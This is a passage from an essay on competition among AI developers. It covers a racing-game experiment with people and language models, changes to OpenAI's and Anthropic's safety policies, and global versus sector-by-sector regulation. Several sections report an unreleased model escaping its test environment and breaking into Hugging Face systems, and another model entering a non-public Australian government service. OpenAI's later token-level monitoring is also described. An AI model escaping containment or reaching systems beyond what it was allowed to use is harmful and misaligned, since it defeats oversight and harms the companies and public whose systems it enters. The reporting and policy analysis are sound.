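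The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. However, the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups. Once the researchers adjusted for such differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant.

With their main predictions unsupported, the researchers looked for other patterns. The one in the paper's title, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, is fragile. It holds for rounds after both players had chosen Safe, but even there it is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level if the analysis accounts for each player's first move ($p = 0.048$), and not significant if it doesn't ($p = 0.113$). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival played Safe, those who were behind were, if anything,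 less likely to choose Unsafe again.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor. In the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. This finding isn't secure either, because it narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.057$) in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout.

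A more basic limitation is that every player had a rival. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe behaviour was due to competition. People might have chosen Unsafe nearly as often when playing alone, since it also paid more in each round.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how language models played the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54 percent for its GPT-5.4-nano, and 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

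The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk (the human figures exclude the first round). The last row comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's mathematical model, in which strategies that earn more become more common.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
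| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Mathematical model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these language models made the sudden switch to safety that the mathematical model predicts at the highest risk. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closer, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The mathematical model fits the human choices best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread, which suggests that people were not calculating their interests very precisely.

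GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with its rival's last move, which was the best single predictor of what people would do. People also varied much more. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. In some races, the researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

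It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well have understood the game better.

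### More companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model showed the steady rise in risk that *Racing to the Precipice* would usually predict as teams join a race.

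Adding companies also changed the payoffs, so the comparison does not test that prediction in isolation. If everyone plays Safe, each company earns 1 unit a round with two companies, a third of a unit with three and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 units with five. A model might respond to the change in payoffs rather than to the number of rivals.

When GPT-5-nano was given no description of its executive, it chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time while leading and 33 percent while last, as the human study's title would suggest. When the executive was described as bold, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time while leading and 50 percent while last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because Unsafe moves put a company in the lead, so the leaders were mostly companies that already took more risks. The same problem affects the human results, in which winners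 chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

### From players to companies

Experiments like these can show that a mechanism is possible. People with no stake in AI seem to take more risks when a rival does, at least when the experiment rewards speed. If managers react the same way, one careless developer could make others less careful, and rules that let developers see their rivals' safety work might help.

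The experiments cannot show how often this happens in companies. A player who wins £2 in a twenty-minute session has no customers, regulators or shareholders, and cannot negotiate with the other player. A setback in the game also harms only the player who took the risk, whereas a real disaster would harm other people too. Real developers might therefore be more reckless than the players, or more careful because they have far more to lose.

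Companies' conduct is better evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Outsiders can sometimes see that a company lowered a safeguard, but they can rarely tell whether it would have kept the safeguard without a rival, so it is hard to show that competition caused the lapse.

### Shorter tests and missing monitoring

According to 2025 reports cited by The Decoder, OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness at the company, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

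OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, explains part of the change. The April 2025 version requires automated tests of every model it covers before release. Slower investigations, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or studies in biology laboratories, take place if an internal safety group wants more evidence.

A company may shorten its reviews because it is hurrying to beat a rival or because it has better tools. Automated tests can make far more attempts in a day than human testers, but they are likely to miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Review length is weak evidence of quality unless one knows what the longer reviews used to find and whether the shorter ones still find it. The reports are therefore consistent with a race to the bottom but do not establish one.

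A clearer lapse came to light in the summer of 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

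On this account, a bad forecast caused the lapse, not pressure from a rival. Competition could still have contributed, for instance by leaving staff less time to consider what the model might do. Monitoring also uses computing power that could go into building better models. But no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI left the monitoring off for such a reason, so this lapse shouldn't count as an example of racing.

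### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* also has a section on what happens if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm this rigorously, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if three conditions hold:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
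- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is about marginal risk, the danger one more model adds to what already exists. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal to give the same help protects fewer people. It still protects some, since OpenAI's model may be easier to use or better at the task, and the rival may later fix or withdraw its model.

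Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it was published. The clause could not by itself start an endless spiral, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. But it does allow the least careful developer to lower the minimum that OpenAI sets for itself. The condition on overall risk limits the drop, though OpenAI would judge whether that condition was met.

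OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model on 1 September. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expects competition might affect its safeguards, but not that competition has already affected them. OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should at least be able to tell if the company uses it.

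### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, quoted by PC Gamer, made a firmer commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

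In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

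The new policy makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
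| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. In formal models such as *Racing to the Precipice*, this is when the leader is most tempted to cut safety. The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor at the frontier is careless. Uncertainty can also keep it from applying, because Anthropic needs "strong evidence" that its competitors are being careful and acknowledges that it will often lack the information. Under the policy, the company would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

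This change is the best public evidence that competition has weakened a developer's approach to safety, because the company cited competition as a reason. But the company was explaining an unpopular decision, and citing rivals wins more sympathy than citing profit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi judged that blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the change but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

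Anthropic gave up a promise about the future. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that the company did not lower any protection it already had. But it moved some planned protections, including a high standard of security against theft, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It also added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Competition therefore probably deprived the public of a commitment that would have mattered in a later emergency, but the policy change did not itself make any existing model less safe.

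### Why a company might be careful anyway

Developers also have selfish reasons to invest in safety. The models that broke into Hugging Face also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A company that cannot contain its models risks losing its data and the trust of customers who give those models access to their data.

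After the breach, OpenAI required new monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models. The system checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, this takes about 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI also slowed some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and a new model's hacking ability as the developments behind the company's concern. These measures show that OpenAI does not always put speed first. But it adopted them only after a public failure, so they are weaker evidence that it would make similar sacrifices to prevent the next one.

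Concern for reputation can both strengthen and weaken safety commitments. A developer that publishes its safety goals and reports on its progress, as Anthropic now does, will be embarrassed if it misses them. Anthropic's promise to adopt competitors' better safeguards could even start a modest race to the top, though only for safeguards that require little sacrifice from it. But the criticism Anthropic received for withdrawing its pause commitment might lead other companies to promise less.

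Both companies now ask for rules that would bind their rivals too. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. In October 2026, OpenAI called for joint action by developers and for government measures that "shift incentives". It later argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and said its own pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). These statements fit the view that competition penalizes developers for taking safety measures. But a leading company might also make them because it hoped rules would burden smaller competitors more. Support for a specific rule that disadvantaged the company itself would be a better sign of sincerity.

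## Proposals for a single global regime and the objections to them

Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that bind their rivals too, but rules from the US government would not apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek. In Gan's model, restraint by one of the three laboratories achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, and a long American pause could put Chinese developers ahead. Supporters of a single global regime conclude that only an international authority can restrain a race between states.

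The most dangerous abilities of general models also cross sectors and borders. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. An Australian rule on AI products in hospitals would not have prevented this, because the model was not a medical product, and Australia has no authority over how an American company trains its models.

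This reasoning supports an agreement smaller than a worldwide one, at least at first. The leading developers are all American or Chinese, so two governments could currently bind them all. Other countries would matter more over time, because a lasting limit on the two leaders would let others catch up and give companies a reason to move.

### Inspectors, chips and limits on training

In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Members would declare their largest data centres and training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations and test the models.

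An AI agency modelled closely on the IAEA would monitor the countries that are behind while the United States and China kept racing. The IAEA checks countries without nuclear weapons, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains. To restrain the race, an AI agency would need access to American and Chinese data centres.

Another proposal would control who gets computing power. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. The countries where these companies are based could allow chip sales only to buyers who accept inspections and safety rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a similar bargain over nuclear technology. But this arrangement would not by itself slow the countries that control the chips.

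A treaty could instead limit the size of training runs everywhere. The total computation $C$ that a data centre can perform is roughly

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the number of operations each can perform per second, $u$ is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and $t$ is the time in seconds. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed. It could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days. If a treaty set its limit there, inspectors who visited once a year could easily miss a violation, so they would need frequent visits or continuous records from the chips.

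The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of capability every year, then after three years the original limit would allow developers to train a model that would once have needed eight times as much computation.

Governments might not need special technology to check compliance with such a treaty. A more recent article in AI Frontiers, an online magazine, argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. Auditors who can read internal plans and talk to staff might notice a forbidden project that chip records would miss. But they would also see trade secrets and perhaps military secrets, and two governments that accuse each other of spying would find that hard to accept.

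### Too many uses for one agency

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study technology and security, reject the nuclear model altogether. They argue that AI is more general than nuclear technology and harder to keep from others, and that its strategic value increases gradually.

Nuclear technology has few important uses. It supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and it matters geopolitically mainly because of the bomb. AI, by contrast, has uses in almost every industry, and anyone can download and modify many advanced models. Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that AI should be treated like a weapon of mass destruction because it might help someone build one. They note that more physics PhDs would also help a country build such weapons, but nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons.

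AI has too many uses for one agency to supervise them all in practice, but the designs above mostly concern how developers train models. Fewer than a dozen companies compete at or near the frontier. A government can inspect a nuclear power station without approving every appliance that uses its electricity, and an international agency could likewise inspect a training run without deciding how hospitals may use the model.

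The comparison with PhDs also understates how quickly AI can multiply expertise. Universities take years to train each physicist, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it finishes training it. Horowitz and Kahn could reasonably call the danger uncertain in June 2025. It remains uncertain for weapons of mass destruction, but the 2026 tests of Kimi K3 and its American rivals leave less doubt about hacking.

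AI's generality makes it harder for a global regime to offer countries an acceptable bargain. A country that renounces nuclear weapons can still build reactors, but one that limits its most capable AI might give up faster growth and new medicines as well as military uses, because the same model could provide all three. Governments would therefore be giving up more than most members of the NPT do, and would want more in return.

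Nuclear history may still be useful to AI policy without a nuclear-style agency. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that AI policy can borrow other concepts from nuclear arms control, such as the gradual growth of norms that made certain uses of nuclear weapons taboo. Similar norms for AI could develop between governments that would never admit inspectors, although a norm against using a technology does little to stop governments from building it.

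### Keeping rivals from the inputs

The second objection is about excludability, or how far a government can keep others from getting a technology or its inputs. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They think chips are the closest equivalent in AI but a poor one, and cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

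The United States has since had more than a year to prove them wrong, with mixed results. It still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China. The best chip that Chinese companies may buy with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But for a long time Chinese companies could legally rent better chips in other countries, because the controls covered physical exports and not remote access.

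Even the physical controls are hard to enforce, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singapore company provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. In November 2026, the US criminal investigation was still open, and Malaysia was still investigating whether chips had left the country.

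A chip inspectorate that needed two years to find out where the chips had gone would be far too slow, since developers can train a new model in months. Politics may also have caused some of the delay. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. An independent agency would have no trade truce of its own to protect, although its member governments could still pressure it.

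The American rule of 19 November was meant to close this rental gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule as requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. The earlier shift from buying chips to renting them abroad was a form of displacement.

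Chips are also only one of the inputs to AI, and governments find some of the others much harder to control.

| Input | How well can a government keep it from rivals? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Fairly well, with leaks | Chinese developers have far less computing power, despite smuggling |
| Rented computing power | Poorly until November 2026 | Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia |
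| A closed model's abilities | Only in part | Chinese organisations used the output of American models in training |
| Published weights | Not at all | Anyone can download them, and nobody can recall them |
| Research ideas | For a few months | DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after four months |

A report by RAND, an American research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and argues that physical and non-physical assets pose different problems for governments. AI depends on both. Inspectors can count chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but a finished model fits on a few hard drives. A global regime would have little control over a leaked model, so it would have to act before or during training.

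The expected delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that the chip controls have still had some value. Even Horowitz and Kahn, who doubt that export controls can prevent the technology from spreading, say that they give the controlling country time before competitors catch up.

How long that period lasts depends on how soon China can make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying this because he belongs to the government responsible for the controls. Chinese commentators think more restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Both could be right, since the controls may hold China back for years and also shorten the time until it no longer needs American chips. Once China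 can supply itself, a chip-based regime would work only if China let inspectors into its factories.

The smuggling record is weaker evidence against a regime that China joined voluntarily. It shows that the United States struggles to keep chips from companies in China while the Chinese government opposes the controls. Under an agreement that China wanted to keep, Chinese police and customs officers would also be looking for illegal chips. The danger would then be that the Chinese or American government itself cheated, and smuggling investigations provide little evidence of how well inspectors could detect that.

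### A gradual or a decisive advantage

The third objection is that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no obvious threshold that a treaty could stop states from crossing. A country either has the bomb or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position in the world. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much the first bomb matters. An old machine gun or aircraft carrier has no such effect. They think AI resembles these ordinary technologies because its value depends on how well it performs, so a state doesn't acquire it at any single moment.

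The contrast is overstated for nuclear weapons. The first bomb matters enormously, but the superpowers also cared a great deal about the number and accuracy of their weapons. Governments have also limited weapons whose value increases by degrees, as they did with battleships in 1922. Any limit on such weapons is somewhat arbitrary, but it can work if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

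Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Even without a sudden breakthrough, gradual progress can turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one if it is fast enough. People disagree about whether AI development is an arms race because they disagree about whether such a lead would last.

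The answer affects how good inspections would have to be. Suppose that a state gains $G$ if it breaks the agreement without detection and loses $L$ if inspectors catch it, for example because its rivals start racing again. If inspectors catch a violation with probability $q$, cheating does not pay as long as

$$q > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If the gain from an undetected violation equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need to catch only half of violations to deter cheating. If the gain is nineteen times the loss, they need to catch 95 percent, which is about the standard the IAEA sets for the most sensitive nuclear material. If the winner could dominate the world permanently, the gain might be so large that no realistic inspections would be enough.

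Limits on AI would therefore be easiest to enforce in the world Horowitz and Kahn describe, where a small violation brings a small advantage, and hardest if a lead could be decisive, which is also when governments would have most to fear from a race. The two sides might still keep such an agreement if each believed that a secret project could cause a disaster at home too, which would reduce the expected gain from cheating. Mutual vulnerability had a similar effect in the nuclear case.

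### Several institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects several institutions to govern AI (a "regime complex") instead of a single agency. Its *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex* argues that AI raises too many different problems and involves too many actors for one institution to handle. The UN's 39-member advisory body on AI also assumed in its December 2023 report that there would be several institutions.

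The paper gives three reasons why a decentralised arrangement may suit AI. Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time, such as explaining the science to governments and regulating military uses. Each can choose its members, so a small group with relevant expertise does not have to wait for every country to agree. Governments can also start with non-binding principles when a treaty is not possible, then strengthen them as the technology develops.

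Carnegie compares AI governance with climate governance, where a UN treaty coexists with a scientific panel, development banks and coalitions of cities. It treats cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers left governance there extremely fragmented. Without a central authority, institutions can duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and it is harder to hold governments to account. Countries can also choose whichever forum suits them or set up rival ones. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These could be the start of a rival bloc, though they might also help poorer countries that Western initiatives have neglected.

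The paper lists four jobs for a regime complex: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and promoting collective security. Governments can make progress on the first three even if some countries stay out, but a limit on the race does little for collective security unless the leading competitors accept it. A regime complex offers no special way to get their agreement. Carnegie acknowledges that competition among governments and companies will work against any global regulation.

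A regime complex could still include a strict agreement on training. The United States and China could negotiate one while other institutions dealt with medical standards or scientific reports. Nuclear governance also combines a near-universal treaty and an inspection agency with bilateral agreements. The more important disagreement is over whether governments should seek binding limits on frontier AI at all. Horowitz and Kahn think that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work with existing regulators and standards bodies.

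### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the two countries can cooperate on safety in practical ways while they compete. The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to Xiao. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue.

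The United States and China described the purpose of their AI dialogue differently. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's foreign ministry announced only a dialogue, and spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals is easier to discuss than the race itself, because both governments want to do it and neither has to slow its own AI development.

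In September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The connection to trade gives both sides a reason to keep meeting, but because of it, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about safety.

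Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before the meeting, Trump said both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

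The channel has few public rules. In September, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even a well-run channel would do more to prevent such mistakes than to slow development, because neither side would have to change what it builds.

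Bessent had larger ambitions for the talks and said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agenda did not mention such an exchange. Shared testing methods would be useful even without a treaty, because neither government can judge the other's safety claims without knowing how the other tests models. They would also be a first step towards a common minimum safety standard, but only if both governments then required their companies to pass the tests.

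Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Bessent reported an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, and insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

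None of the announced agreements limits the size of training runs, lets inspectors into data centres or creates an authority above the two governments. The United States has tightened its chip controls while the talks continue. If Washington wanted a bargain like the NPT's, the obvious offer to China would be access to chips in return for inspections, but Washington has so far kept chips off the agenda. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

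## The argument for regulating AI sector by sector

Horowitz and Kahn reject a nuclear-style agency for AI and would rather upgrade existing institutions. In AI Frontiers, they point out that national and international bodies already govern almost every field where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. They suggest several models: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA); the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel; the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies; and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. These all deal with the safe and coordinated use of widely available things, whereas the nuclear regime tries to stop a technology from spreading.

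Horowitz and Kahn expect clear AI standards to build trust between countries, but they do not claim that such standards would end a race. Someone who wants sector rules to do that as well needs a longer argument:

1. The harm that AI does depends on what people use it for.
2. Existing regulators know their fields, so they can judge these uses better than a new AI agency could.
3. A safety floor that binds every seller in a market removes what a company could gain by undercutting its rivals on safety.
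4. Rival countries can agree on narrow rules more easily than on a treaty covering all of AI.
5. Sector rules can therefore reduce racing where a global regime cannot.

### How far harm depends on use

A general model might discriminate when it screens job applicants, produce unsuitable material when it writes for children, and reveal a client's secrets when it drafts legal documents. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a rule on the model itself would have to ignore these differences. Regulators could target little except technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues think these properties are often poor proxies for harm and recommend regulating uses instead.

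A model acquires some dangerous abilities in training, whatever its intended use, and every product built on the model inherits them, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's examples include hacking and help with biological weapons. A health regulator that checks how well a model summarises patient records has no reason to test whether the model could also break into the hospital's network.

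The harm from a product that does its job badly depends on what it is used for, but this is much less true of harm from a model that is good at something dangerous. Governments worry particularly about these dangerous abilities, which are also part of what they are racing for.

### How regulators approve an aircraft

Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner, it must satisfy a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The manufacturer and the regulator first agree which safety requirements apply to the design. The manufacturer then uses analyses, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design meets them. If the evidence is good enough, the regulator certifies the design. It also certifies the factory and each finished aircraft, and it must approve later changes. Airlines need their own certificates, and a separate agency investigates accidents.

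A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be expected to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No company can demonstrate this by flying, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

Engineers rely on the structure of the design instead. Suppose two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in any given hour is about one in 10 billion. This reasoning works only if the systems are independent, and two copies of the same AI model would tend to make the same mistakes.

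*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies the methods of flight-control engineering to AI, and one of its main questions is "What is the system?" An engineer can answer this for an autopilot, which has defined inputs and a defined job, but it is much harder to answer for a model that millions of people use for different things.

Aviation regulators have been cautious about AI. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap starts with systems that stop learning before they enter service. In a 2020 study of the industry, summarised in Gupta (2020), Will Hunt favours using AI first in areas such as maintenance and route planning, then applying the lessons to flight control.

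Higgins (2025) wrote in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that about 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, but that the risk to passengers on US airlines had been almost zero for five years. This slightly understated the risk, since a collision near Washington in January 2025 killed all 64 people aboard a regional airliner. But US airlines carry hundreds of millions of passengers a year, so the risk was still tiny. Better engines and navigation explain some of this safety record, but regulators made many of the improvements compulsory.

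### How regulators approve medicines and medical software

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must usually test it on animals and then in three rounds of human trials. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Congress began to require evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It began to require evidence of effectiveness as well in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries.

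The FDA regulates much medical AI as medical devices and asks for more evidence when a device could do more harm. The riskiest devices usually need clinical trials. Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI devices, most of which help to read medical images. Because software changes often, a company can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for making and testing future updates.

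*Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by Özcan, compares regulation in aviation, pharmaceuticals, food and nuclear energy. In these industries, the government commonly defines how much risk is acceptable, the company must show that its product meets the standard, and outside inspectors check at the start and again later. AI developers, by contrast, mostly regulate themselves.

General models are hard to fit into this system. Wang and colleagues explain that a tool built for one task has an obvious test. The developer sets aside data with known answers, such as scans from patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed, and counts how often the tool is right. Other evaluators can repeat the test. A general model has no single task, so evaluators use collections of questions that often bear little resemblance to how people use the model.

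A sector regulator can avoid part of this problem by approving a narrow product instead of the model inside it. If the product is allowed to do only one job, the regulator can test it on that job. This works less well for a general chatbot that gives medical advice, because its developer does not sell it as a medical product.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

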